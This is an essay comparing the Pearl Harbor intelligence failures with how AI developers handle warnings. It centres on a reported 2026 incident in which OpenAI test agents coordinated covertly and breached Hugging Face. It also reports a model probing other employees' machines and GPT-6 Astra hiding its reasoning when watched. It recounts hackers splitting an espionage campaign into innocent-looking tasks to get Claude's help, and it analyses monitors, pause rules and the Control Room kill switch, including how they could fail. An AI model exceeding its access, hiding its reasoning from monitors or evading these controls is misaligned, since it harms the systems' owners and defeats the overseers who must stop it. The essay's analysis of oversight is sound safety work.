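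OpenAI's reply appears in a longer Chinese summary of the same article, 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). Spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every security report or concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He said OpenAI was improving its security as its models became more capable, recognised that it had to move faster, and had slowed some of its AI development. His reply does not contradict the employees' account of the emails.

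The emails make this stronger evidence than the employees' recollections alone would be. But the warning concerned monitoring in general, not any of the particular signals that staff saw from May onwards. It is unclear which executives replied. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved.

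The employees successfully escalated their warning to people with the authority to require better monitoring. Those people chose speed because of pressure to meet a deadline, not because of divided responsibility or secrecy. Short had felt a similar pressure in 1941, when he stayed at his lowest alert level partly because a higher one would have interrupted training and delayed bombers bound for the Philippines. The disruption from a higher alert was immediately obvious to him, while the harm it might prevent was uncertain.

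It is harder to judge how much deadline pressure contributed to the July attack. It was probably one reason the tests were poorly monitored, and better monitoring might have exposed the agents in time. But OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack, so no launch depended directly on that model's results. No direct evidence shows that a deadline influenced the advice of 27 June or the restart on 7 July, either. OpenAI may have resumed the tests after two days because it was in a hurry, or because it sincerely believed the repair had solved the problem.

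After the attack, OpenAI paused some training of models intended for release, which it says delayed its research at significant cost. Going a few more days without cybersecurity tests in early July would almost certainly have cost much less.

### Would the present monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This monitoring uses AI to check a model's actions and chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) for signs of cheating or attempts to get around restrictions. Before the attack, OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its main training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the intrusion.

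The claim rests on OpenAI's own retrospective evaluations, in which it found the monitors "very effective" at flagging activity related to the incident. For its wider review of past training and testing, OpenAI had used findings from the investigation to improve its monitoring for these particular behaviours. If the monitors it evaluated included those improvements, OpenAI tested them partly on a case it had adjusted them to catch. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

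Even so, the claim is plausible. Many agents were explicit about what they were doing, and one wrote of the attack, "This is arguably unauthorized." There was also enough time to act, because the agents set up their new message board about two and a half days before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face. A monitor that took a day to notice the board could still have given more than a day's warning.

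OpenAI does not say how many false alarms the same monitors would have raised. With tens of thousands of agents running at once, even a small false-alarm rate could have paged staff hundreds of times, enough to cause alert fatigue.

An alert also has to lead someone to stop the test. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the breach, and responders traced it to the right test, but the test continued. A page on 9 or 10 July might not have led anyone to stop the test either, unless OpenAI had also changed its escalation rules, as it has since begun to do.

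In September, according to 凤凰网, OpenAI disclosed that its new safeguards had failed to stop its latest model from reaching the internet, and that a review had found earlier unauthorised access that nobody had noticed at the time. It is unclear whether the chain-of-thought monitors covered those cases. Blumenthal adds that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September, as "less monitorable" and reported signs that the model hid its reasoning when it knew it was being watched. Monitors that could have caught the agents in July might therefore miss similar behaviour by a newer model.

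## Hindsight and the limits of the comparison

Anyone who now criticises OpenAI's staff for letting a test continue on 27 June 2026 knows what its agents did two weeks later. The staff did not know. Everyone who has judged the commanders of 1941 has had the same advantage, and this is one of several reasons for caution in applying Pearl Harbor to AI developers. The argument for applying it runs as follows:

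1. The warnings of 1941 were good enough to act on.
2. The way the services were organised explains why nobody acted on them, more than chance or individual fault does.
3. AI developers share the features that mattered.
4. So AI developers are prone to the same failure.

### Did the intercepts point to Pearl Harbor?

In a 1991 article, republished by HistoryNet, David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, rejected Wohlstetter's view that noise had hidden the signals of the attack: "There were no true signals, no clear indications of the attack." Japan never told its ambassadors or consuls about the plan, and it sent the strike force no radio message that mentioned Pearl Harbor, so even perfect codebreaking could not have revealed the plan.

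By December 1941 American codebreakers could solve most messages in Japan's main embassy cipher within hours, but they understood only 10 to 15% of each message in the main naval code, which carried the fleet's operational traffic.

Between 1 August and 6 December 1941, 20 intercepts dealt with ship movements in Hawaii and 59 with those in the Philippines. Kahn cited these figures in reply to writers who thought Japanese questions about ships at Pearl Harbor gave the plan away. He also argued that the Japanese carriers' radio silence caused so little alarm because their signals had vanished in February and July too, and both times American analysts had guessed correctly that the carriers were near Japan.

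All this is strong evidence that nobody could have predicted the attack from the intercepts, but much weaker evidence that nobody should have prepared for one. To justify manning the guns, an officer needed to know only that war was close and that an air raid was a serious possibility. Washington had told Hawaii that war was close. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that an air attack on Pearl Harbor had been a standard scenario in the fleet's annual exercises since 1928. In August 1941 a Honolulu newspaper ran the headline "General Short Sees Danger of Oahu Air Raid".

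Comparing Short with the other Army commanders does not rely on hindsight, because they knew no more than he did about how the crisis would end. They answered similar messages with stronger measures, but stronger measures did not guarantee safety. Kahn points out that the forces in the Philippines had their own machine for reading Japan's embassy messages, and the Japanese still surprised them.

Historians also disagree about why the Americans had so little naval intelligence. Kahn credits Japan's "hermetic security", and U.S. Naval Institute's *How Japanese Did It* (2009) likewise stresses Japanese deception and secrecy. Parker's *A New View of Pearl Harbor* (1986) blames a lack of American codebreakers, because the Navy had put much of its effort into diplomatic messages. Kahn dismisses Parker's reading of naval messages that the Americans intercepted in 1941 but solved only later. He says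 it looks convincing only in hindsight.

Kahn may be right about what those messages would have revealed, but Parker's point about resources still matters. An organisation's choice of where to look partly determines which signals it gets. OpenAI did not by default monitor the kind of test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, so during the attack its staff had almost nothing to interpret. An inquiry that examines only how people handled the warnings they received would miss this kind of failure.

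### How knowing the outcome changes a judgement

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable after learning its outcome. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in three experiments published in 1975 (reprinted as Fischhoff 2003, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*). He later wrote in *Hindsight bias* (available through O'Reilly) that Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced the work.

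In the first experiment, students read a description of about 150 words of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Each of the other four groups also read a sentence stating that one of the outcomes had happened, and for three of those groups the sentence was false. The table gives the average estimates from one run of the Gurkha case.

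| Outcome | Estimate by students who did not know the outcome | Estimate by students who read that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. The reported outcome seemed more likely in all of them, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reporting a false outcome had this effect too, so the students were not simply recognising that the true outcome had been predictable.

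Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the relevance of each fact on a seven-point scale. Those who read that the British had won gave an average rating of 5.8 to the fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1. The Japanese request for reports on where ships were berthed, later nicknamed the "bomb plot" message, may have seemed more important after the attack for the same reason.

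In the second experiment, 80 students read an outcome and then tried to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. Members of an inquiry face much the same task when they judge what a reasonable officer would have expected in November 1941.

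FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these results, with 890 participants, and two failed attempts. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain.

Even at its original size, the hindsight effect would not make a remote possibility look obvious. Reading about an outcome roughly doubled its odds on average. If a fair observer in late November 1941 would have given an air raid on Oahu a 5% chance, doubling the odds would make it about 10%. But Fischhoff found larger effects for less likely outcomes, and members of an inquiry spend months on the evidence instead of half an hour. It seems right to distrust anyone who says the attack was obvious, and to rely more on what people wrote before it. For example, Short's telegram about sabotage was already an incomplete answer to his orders on the day he sent it.

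Hindsight affects judgements of the Tumbler Ridge case even more, because almost everyone who reads about the shooter's messages already knows that she killed eight people. A fairer test, based on Fischhoff's design, would mix her conversations of June 2025 with those of a hundred other users banned over violence, and ask experienced reviewers who do not recognise the case which users they would refer to the police. If they picked her and only a few others, OpenAI made a poor decision with the evidence it had. If they picked forty, or missed her, the decision was much more defensible.

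### Could better organisation have prevented it?

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that no reorganisation can prevent intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, the people judging it are torn between interpretations, and reforms decay. He attributed the major failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and much less to analysts who missed the relevant data.

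Betts also thought the usual remedies were either impractical, because leaders have too little time, or created new problems while solving old ones. These remedies include worst-case analysis, appointing a devil's advocate and consolidating organisations. Planning for the worst case every week produces constant alerts. People can discount a devil's advocate because disagreeing is the advocate's job. Consolidating the Hawaii commands under one officer would have closed the gap between the Army and the Navy, but if that officer had been Kimmel, his planner's view that there was no chance of a raid might have determined the Army's alert level too.

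Events in Hawaii give Betts some support. Herron put the islands on full alert in June 1940, and Short did so in July 1941, under much the same divided arrangements as in December, so those arrangements did not make inaction inevitable. Short's judgement mattered, and so did luck. Lieutenant Tyler happened to be expecting American bombers, and the Army's radio link to Hawaii failed when Marshall needed it.

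Short, Kimmel, Stark, Turner and Gerow each relied on someone else without checking. Individual fault does not sufficiently explain why so many experienced officers made the same mistake, so it is reasonable to look for a common cause in how they divided their work.

Betts's argument refutes the claim that good organisation would have prevented the disaster, but it is compatible with the claim that good organisation would have made the disaster less likely. In the experiments with teams of AI agents, appointing a safety lead usually improved results, which suggests that organisation can change the odds. The experiments are weak evidence of how much it would have changed them in 1941.

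### How reliable are the inquiries?

Most of the evidence about organisation comes from the inquiries, whose members were often under political pressure. *Every Cryptologist Should Know about Pearl Harbor*, by the NSA historian Johnson, describes the Roberts Commission's hearings as brief and extremely hostile to Kimmel and Short. The Army and Navy inquiries of 1944 took place during a presidential election campaign in which Republicans wanted to use the disaster against Roosevelt. Their candidate, Thomas Dewey, knew about the codebreaking, but an emissary from Marshall persuaded him not to use that knowledge.

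The joint committee of 1945–46 had six Democrats and four Republicans. Two of the Republicans, both senators, wrote the minority report. The other two signed the majority report, although one of them, Frank Keefe, attached additional views (Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack, title page). Party loyalty therefore explains only part of the disagreement.

A finding that faults the organisation can also be convenient, because it spares individuals. OpenAI, for example, admitted weaknesses in escalation before the Hugging Face attack but named no one who made a decision. The Pearl Harbor inquiries are less open to this suspicion because they also blamed officers by name.

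The witnesses' memories are a more serious problem. Major Clausen interviewed 92 people for Stimson, according to his report in the hearings of the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack. One of them, Colonel Bratton, withdrew much of his earlier account.

The dispute over the "winds" message shows how badly an inquiry can go wrong when it relies on memory. Captain Laurance Safford, who had founded the Navy's codebreaking unit, insisted that the Americans had intercepted Tokyo's coded weather forecast on 4 December. "It meant War--and we knew it meant War," he told Congress in his *Statement Regarding Winds Message* (1946). He also alleged a cover-up. *West Wind Clear* (Hanyok and Mowry, 2008), an NSA history of the affair, reports that both the Army Board and the Navy Court believed the message had been intercepted and concluded that it had warned of an attack on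 Pearl Harbor.

Those inquiries had never questioned Safford critically. When the joint committee did, his story did not withstand the questioning, according to an excerpt from the same history, O'Reilly's *Examining Safford's Version(s) of Events*. ibiblio's *The "Winds Code Messages"* reproduces the committee's conclusion that he was "honestly mistaken". American monitors did hear a genuine "winds" phrase, but it was the one for Britain, and they heard it more than five hours after the attack began. Even an earlier broadcast would have revealed only that relations with a country were in danger, not that Hawaii was a target.

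Commander Alwin Kramer, who had delivered Magic for the Navy, was Safford's most important potential witness. When Safford first wrote to him in 1943, Kramer remembered a different message, from the morning of the attack. He later testified that a "winds" message had arrived, then said in 1945 that he was less sure, and in 1946 recalled only a slip of paper with two or three lines of Japanese. Hanyok and Mowry found no sign that anyone had pressured him.

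Fischhoff describes a study that may help explain such changes. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events. Months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they thought had occurred. Witnesses to a disaster have stronger reasons to remember having foreseen it. Kimmel told Congress that if he had known of the "winds" message he "would have gone to sea with the fleet". But he had not done so when he learned that American intelligence had lost track of Japan's carriers, which was true and more relevant.

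The inquiries are therefore most reliable where they rest on papers from 1941, such as Short's reply, which bears the markings of the people who let it pass. These papers support the findings about divided responsibility well. The inquiries are much less reliable on who urged whom to send a warning and what a commander would have done with one more intercept.

There is no good evidence that Roosevelt knew of the attack and let it happen to bring the country into the war, as some writers have argued. No intercept that the Americans had decrypted named the target, and the "winds" message did not exist. A former naval reservist said he had tracked the Japanese fleet from radio signals, but he could not tell Navy experts where his bearings had come from, and the Japanese say the fleet kept complete radio silence. The supposed motive is also weak, because an attack on a fleet with its guns manned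 would still have started a war, and Japan was about to attack the Philippines anyway.

### Warnings that people acted on

Even an accurate inquiry into Pearl Harbor would leave a selection problem, because disasters lead to inquiries and warnings that people handled well usually do not. The introduction to an interview with Betts in War Room, an online journal of the U.S. Army War College, makes this point about thwarted attacks, which it calls "far more numerous".

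Suppose developers received 100 serious warnings and mishandled ten, and investigators found divided responsibility in eight of those ten. The significance of that finding depends on how often responsibility was also divided in the other 90 cases, which nobody investigated.

| Successes with divided responsibility | Failure rate with divided responsibility | Failure rate without it |
|---|---|---|
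| 72 of 90 | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| 18 of 90 | 8 of 26 (31%) | 2 of 74 (3%) |

In the first row, divided responsibility does not change the risk of failure, and in the second it raises that risk about elevenfold. Investigators who studied only the ten failures could not distinguish between these situations.

Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, dealt with this problem in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* by comparing failures with successes. He concluded that success requires precise intelligence about the particular attack and leaders willing to listen to it and act, and that it does not depend mainly on imagination or better analysis.

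One of Dahl's cases is the Battle of Midway, six months after Pearl Harbor. Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025) recounts how Commander Rochefort's codebreakers in Hawaii, who could still read only a small part of Japan's naval messages, learned that a large operation was coming. They worked out from Japan's map grid that the target, "AF", was Midway. To test this, the Americans had Midway send an unencrypted radio message saying it was short of fresh water, and they soon intercepted a Japanese report that AF was short of water.

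Other Navy codebreakers disagreed with Rochefort's team, and Admiral Chester Nimitz, Kimmel's successor, had to choose between them. Safford's *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* (2020), published long after his death, gives the argument for preparing. If no attack came, "we may look silly", but the ships would have time to refuel and return. An attack that found them unready would be another Pearl Harbor. Safford was a partisan of Rochefort and had a poor record on the "winds" message, but the ships' movements support him here. Nimitz had his carriers waiting by 2 June, and they sank four Japanese carriers in the battle that followed.

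Both of Dahl's conditions were present at Midway, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. A reviewer for Strategic Studies Quarterly reports that Dahl found both missing at Pearl Harbor. According to another reviewer, for Air University, the battles differed mainly in their decision-makers. Kahn's evidence favours the first reviewer's account, since the Americans had no intelligence in 1941 that identified the target, as the designator "AF" did for Midway.

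Other things had changed too. The country was at war, so nobody worried about provoking Japan or alarming civilians, and the memory of Pearl Harbor made a false alarm seem like a minor problem. The Navy now also commanded the Army's forces in Hawaii. Midway is good evidence that people can act on an uncertain warning, but it cannot show that a change in organisation was the reason.

### How AI developers differ

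The situation of an AI developer is better than that of the American commanders in some respects and worse in others.

| | American forces in 1941 | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Could not stop the Japanese fleet from sailing | Can stop their own models and close accounts |
| Records | Readers handed back Magic, and nobody recorded who had seen it | Can log what models do and what staff do about it |
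| Speed | Ten days from the war warning to the attack | Agents can escape within hours |
| Volume | 50 to 75 solved intercepts a day, by Kahn's count | Millions of conversations, and tens of thousands of agents in one set of tests |
| Concealment | Japan kept its plan off the air | Users lie about their purpose, and models may hide what they are doing |
| Pressure not to act | Training, aircraft deliveries and fear of provoking Japan | Release dates and competitors |
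| Practice | One attack of this kind | Many smaller incidents to learn from |

The most important difference is probably how much control the recipient of a warning has over the danger, which for an AI developer depends on the kind of danger. A developer can switch off a misbehaving agent or cut off a cyberattacker's access to its model, but closing an account cannot stop a person with a gun.

Anthropic had this power when it found that hackers were using its model Claude for espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them,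 told affected organisations where it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities.

The speed of the attack was unlike anything in 1941. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at times making several requests a second. In one typical sequence, it spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. If a company took a day to pass an alert to the right team, such an attacker could complete several of these sequences in that time.

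The hackers also exploited a weakness familiar from the Pearl Harbor inquiries. They divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and told Claude that they were doing defensive testing for a security firm. Claude worked on the tasks without seeing their malicious purpose. Anthropic attributes the eventual detection to the sustained nature of the attack, so it was the pattern across many requests that revealed this purpose.

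Anthropic had a team whose job was to investigate misuse, and the company could ban accounts while it investigated. This fits the view that clear responsibility helps, but one case cannot establish it. The success was partial, because a handful of the intrusions had worked. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long it went unnoticed or whether the company failed to act on earlier alerts.

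The selection problem takes a different form here because Anthropic chose to publish this case and wrote the only full account of it, whereas congressional investigators could question Marshall in public. Malpedia catalogues research on malicious software, and its entry *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) also lists a September 2026 Anthropic report on misuse, with labels for 37 groups. Companies evidently handle many more warnings than the public hears about in detail, but a list of the cases a company caught does not show how many it missed.

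The comparison with 1941 could be closer when a model conceals its plans. A model's written reasoning can be as valuable to the developer that monitors it as Magic was to Washington. Kahn thought codebreaking seemed so complete that it could "seduce its recipients into thinking they are getting all the other nation's secrets". A developer could make the same mistake with a model that leaves its real plan out of its written reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra may have done. Logs of the model's actions, such as the files it opened and the computers it contacted, are harder to falsify, provided the model cannot alter them.

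Commercial rivalry may make inaction more likely than the approach of war did. The Army and the Navy had good reason to want each other ready, whereas a company that pauses its tests may fall behind one that doesn't. OpenAI executives cited release dates when employees asked for better monitoring. But a company that pauses to investigate loses money and time, and rarely has to defend itself from its rivals' weapons in the meantime. Short, by contrast, could not delay his bomber deliveries indefinitely if war was coming.

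AI incidents are frequent, which should give developers an advantage over the commanders in Hawaii, who had no series of small carrier raids to learn from. A developer can count how often its staff dismissed alerts that later proved serious, and can test a new rule on hundreds of cases. This weakens Betts's pessimism somewhat, because much of the difficulty he describes comes from ambiguous evidence, which becomes less ambiguous with practice on cases whose outcomes are known. But frequent incidents can also make staff complacent, as they may have done at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

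### Which premises survive

Each premise survives in a weaker form:

1. The warnings of 1941 were good enough to justify preparing for an air attack, but not to predict one on Pearl Harbor.
2. Divided responsibility and secrecy made inaction more likely. Individual judgement and luck also contributed, and better organisation would have reduced the risk without removing it.
3. AI developers also depend on specialists who each see part of the evidence, and must get it to someone who can act. They have more control and can keep better records, but they have less time, far more signals and commercial reasons to carry on.
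4. AI developers are therefore at risk of a similar failure, but Pearl Harbor cannot show how large the risk is.

This weaker argument applies best to the weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. Betts's account of leaders who hear good advice and dismiss it fits Tumbler Ridge and GPT-4o better, if the advice was as good as it now looks.

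## What the inquiries recommended and what AI developers and lawmakers have done

In its 1946 report, the joint committee that investigated Pearl Harbor recommended organisational changes to make another such surprise less likely. It wanted a single commander at every outpost, so that defence would no longer depend on agreement between an admiral and a general. According to the Central Intelligence Group's study of the report, the committee also recommended "a complete integration of Army and Navy intelligence agencies".

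Even after the attack began, the two services failed to share information promptly, and the need to protect Magic did not cause the delays. On 7 December the Army recovered a chart from a Japanese plane that showed where the carriers were, but the Navy did not see it until the afternoon. Kimmel said he did not learn for two days that Army radar had tracked the departing planes to the north.

The committee also thought both departments regarded intelligence work as "just another tour of duty". It wanted them to choose officers with a talent for the work, keep those officers in it for years and make sure they did not lose promotions as a result. It asked Congress to review laws that hampered American interception of messages and to strengthen the protection of secrets.

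These proposals caused less argument than the verdicts on individuals. The Central Intelligence Group found nothing in the minority report that materially changed the majority's conclusions about intelligence. The committee also saw limits to what reorganisation could do. It gave only "partial credence" to some witnesses' view that the system, rather than any person, was to blame for the disaster, because it believed no system could make up for a lack of alertness and imagination.

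### Seven principles for handling warnings

The report of the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack also sets out 25 principles of administration. Some are too general to guide anyone, such as the one that jealousy will wreck any organisation. Another calls for "preparation for any eventuality", which no organisation has the resources to achieve. This table lists the seven that bear most directly on warnings.

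| No. | Principle, in brief | An example from 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Take nothing for granted when alerting subordinates | The Navy Department assumed Kimmel would know what the burning of codes meant |
| 3 | When in doubt about sending information to an outpost, send it | Stark hesitated over the 1 p.m. deadline |
| 4 | Anyone who delegates authority or gives an order must check the result | Nobody questioned Short's reply |
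| 9 | Never hesitate to ask what an instruction means | Short thought the order to carry out reconnaissance was a mistake but did not tell Washington |
| 14 | Do not restrict secrets so far that the work suffers | The FBI never saw Tokyo's list of the espionage information it wanted |
| 24 | Organise the work so that failures, and the people responsible, can be found | Nobody recorded who had read Magic |
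| 25 | Match authority to responsibility | Bratton had to interpret Magic but could not send a warning |

Under Principle 2, the sender should add an interpretation to a warning before it goes out, even if the interpretation seems obvious. Principle 4 applies once the warning has been sent. The Department of Defense found in 1995 that leaders in Washington had expected the war warning to make Kimmel and Short more vigilant, but "failed to examine closely what they actually were doing".

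The committee supported principle 3 with the case of Stark, who thought the Pacific outposts were already on alert. It agreed that he was entitled to think so, but pointed out that Hawaii was the one exception. An unnecessary message would have done almost no harm at the other outposts, and Hawaii badly needed it. This is a good argument for sending one deadline on one morning, but the committee wrote that doubt should "always" be resolved by sending the information, which goes too far. Washington was decoding dozens of intercepts a day, and a commander who received every doubtful one would have had more irrelevant material to search through. The principle works better if the sender asks whether the information could change what the recipient does.

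Principle 9 begins by condemning an "unapproachable or superior attitude", so it places much of the burden on senior officials. A junior officer is unlikely to question an order if the last person who did so was humiliated. Principle 14 accepts that secrecy is often necessary, and the Army Board's share-or-direct rule applies when it is.

Principles 24 and 25 are the easiest to check because an outsider can ask to see the log of who received a warning, or the document that gives a particular person the power to act on it. Principle 10 requires imagination, which nobody can check by inspecting an organisation.

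### The reforms of 1947 and the attacks of 2001

The government adopted unified command fairly quickly. In December 1946, President Truman approved a plan that placed American forces in the main overseas regions under joint commanders. The National Security Act of 1947 then put the Army, the Navy and a new Air Force under a Secretary of Defense, and created the National Security Council and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The CIA's duties included evaluating intelligence from across the government and passing it to those who needed it.

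Pearl Harbor was only one reason for these changes. Truman had already set up the CIA's forerunner in January 1946, six months before the committee reported. The committee formally recommended merging the Army's and Navy's intelligence agencies, although the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center summarises its advice as centralising American intelligence. Congress did not merge them, and the services kept their own intelligence staffs. The 1947 Act barred the CIA from police work and internal security, to protect Americans from a secret police, so the FBI remained responsible for threats at home.

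These arrangements faced their hardest test on 11 September 2001, when al-Qaeda hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. The 9/11 Commission, which reported in 2004, found that several agencies had held pieces of evidence that nobody put together. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had an American visa. In March it learned that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The government did not add either man to its terrorist watchlist until late August 2001. Al-Mihdhar had left the country, and a watchlist entry might have stopped him from returning that July. Both men were on the plane that hit the Pentagon.

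The FBI also failed to connect its own evidence. In July 2001 an agent in Phoenix suggested in a memo that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flying schools. The next month, agents in Minneapolis who had not seen the memo investigated Zacarias Moussaoui, a flying student whose behaviour had alarmed his instructors. FBI staff made matters worse by overestimating the legal limits on sharing intelligence with criminal investigators.

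The commission concluded that nobody had been in charge of the case across all the agencies. The director of the CIA nominally headed American intelligence, but the Defense Department controlled most of the money and staff. In December 1998 the director, George Tenet, told his deputies in a memo that they were at war with al-Qaeda and should spare no resources. The commission found that the memo had little effect. The warning was clear, but Tenet lacked the authority to make other agencies act on it, as principle 25 would have required.

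The catastrophe showed that creating a central agency does not by itself make people share information. The reforms improved information sharing between the Army and the Navy but left a wide gap between foreign and domestic intelligence, and the hijackers got through it. One catastrophe in 54 years does not prove that the reforms failed, since the attacks they helped to prevent are mostly unknown.

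Congress responded in 2004 by creating a Director of National Intelligence and a National Counterterrorism Center. Wider sharing also made leaks easier. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior Army analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 American diplomatic cables from a network that many thousands of people could use, and gave them to WikiLeaks. The State Department then cut that network's access to its cables.

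### OpenAI's rule for pausing a test

OpenAI has changed much of its procedure since its models broke into Hugging Face. The company explained its main new rule on 18 August in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It works as follows:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators.
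2. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after it finds concerning activity.
3. If the activity is likely to have violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If the teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The fourth step is the most important because it changes the default from carrying on to pausing when people are unsure. In 1941 Short stayed at his lowest alert because nobody told him to do more, and on 27 June 2026 a test continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

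The rule would have helped on 19 July, when responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. If the alert had counted as a likely violation of a critical boundary, they would have been expected to pause the tests within half an hour. The rule might also have changed the decision of 27 June, because that alert was genuine and responders could not have shown it to be false. But the rule would have applied only if they had treated suspicious network activity as a serious violation, even though it came from a hacking test.

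The rule pages three teams. This could protect against one team's mistake if any team can pause the activity alone, but it could also lead to no one acting if each team expects the others to agree first. According to OpenAI's technical report, paged responders can end an experiment, but the report does not name one person who must decide.

The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, although this varies widely. In August, OpenAI required it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. After determining on 7 August that its Astra models might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI extended the requirement to all tool use by those models.

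### Severity triggers and the problem of small signs

The technical report also describes a planned protocol for misbehaviour by models. OpenAI would define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and how they should respond at each level of severity. It would also specify which teams must take part and who can pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart like the one of 7 July. Most of this was still a plan in August. The report says OpenAI "is developing" the escalation triggers and "will identify" the teams.

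Grading signals by severity risks missing early ones, which are often minor. The first message that an agent left for others, on 12 May, was a harmless request for a missing file. But OpenAI's proposed triggers include unauthorised coordination between agents, so staff who followed them should have escalated such a message however trivial it looked.

An earlier test shows how hard the grading can be. In July, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which one of its models had misbehaved, with new monitoring in place. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, after finding that something it had been using was gone, the model logged in to other machines assigned to its user and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter machines belonging to other employees. This did little harm, but exploring other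 people's computers without good reason is the kind of behaviour that matters later. A trigger based on the type of behaviour would catch this case, which one based on damage would miss.

Somebody also has to decide whether a written threshold has been crossed. Soon after the Hugging Face attack, AI safety experts argued that the models might have reached a risk level at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI paused research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, and it later stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. But a company that applies its own threshold has a financial reason to conclude that the threshold has not been reached.

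### Control Room and the cost of centralisation

OpenAI has since built Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter plus* (Olivier, 2026) connects the system with an earlier alert that did not lead to the expected stop.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's Control Room system pauses jobs. When a monitor finds a problem, it can alert staff or pause the job itself, depending on the risk. It sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. This takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly before rechecking them. OpenAI wants to make it immediate.

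A central switch partly solves the problem from late June, when it was unclear who could stop the test. However fast it is, it does not help if responders decide that nothing is wrong. Control Room stops a model from producing more output, but a program that an agent has already started on somebody else's computer could keep running.

Centralisation also creates a single point of failure. In *Control Room*, OpenAI's answer is to stop model output if the system goes down. This is the safer choice, but any fault can then halt all of the company's frontier research, and engineers under pressure may ask for a way around it. The system would also be an obvious target for an agent that wanted to disrupt the company.

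People can be single points of failure too. On the morning of 7 December 1941, the last warning to Hawaii was delayed because Marshall was out riding. A company that sends every serious alert to one executive will face similar delays at weekends or on any day with forty alerts. The person in charge of a case needs a deputy with the same powers, and monitors should be able to stop the most dangerous jobs without waiting for either.

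### Which measures OpenAI has tested

On 18 November OpenAI collected its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), they cover three stages: research, use within the company and release to outsiders. Models now train without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect a model reaching the internet anyway.

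The next table separates the measures that OpenAI has used or tested from those it has only announced.

| Measure | Status | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of models' reasoning and actions | In use | OpenAI's own replays of earlier incidents, and simulated attacks |
| Pause unless the flag is shown to be false | In use by August 2026 | No published figures on how often staff paused, or how fast |
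| Control Room | In use by November 2026 on all frontier research | OpenAI's figure of 35 seconds |
| Automatic stops, without waiting for staff | Planned in August; in use by November | No published record of real cases |
| Severity triggers and clearer powers to decide | Announced in August as work in progress | None published |
| Safety cases before training runs | Early guidelines | None yet |

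A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. In September, OpenAI published its guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It treats full safety cases as "an aspirational north star".

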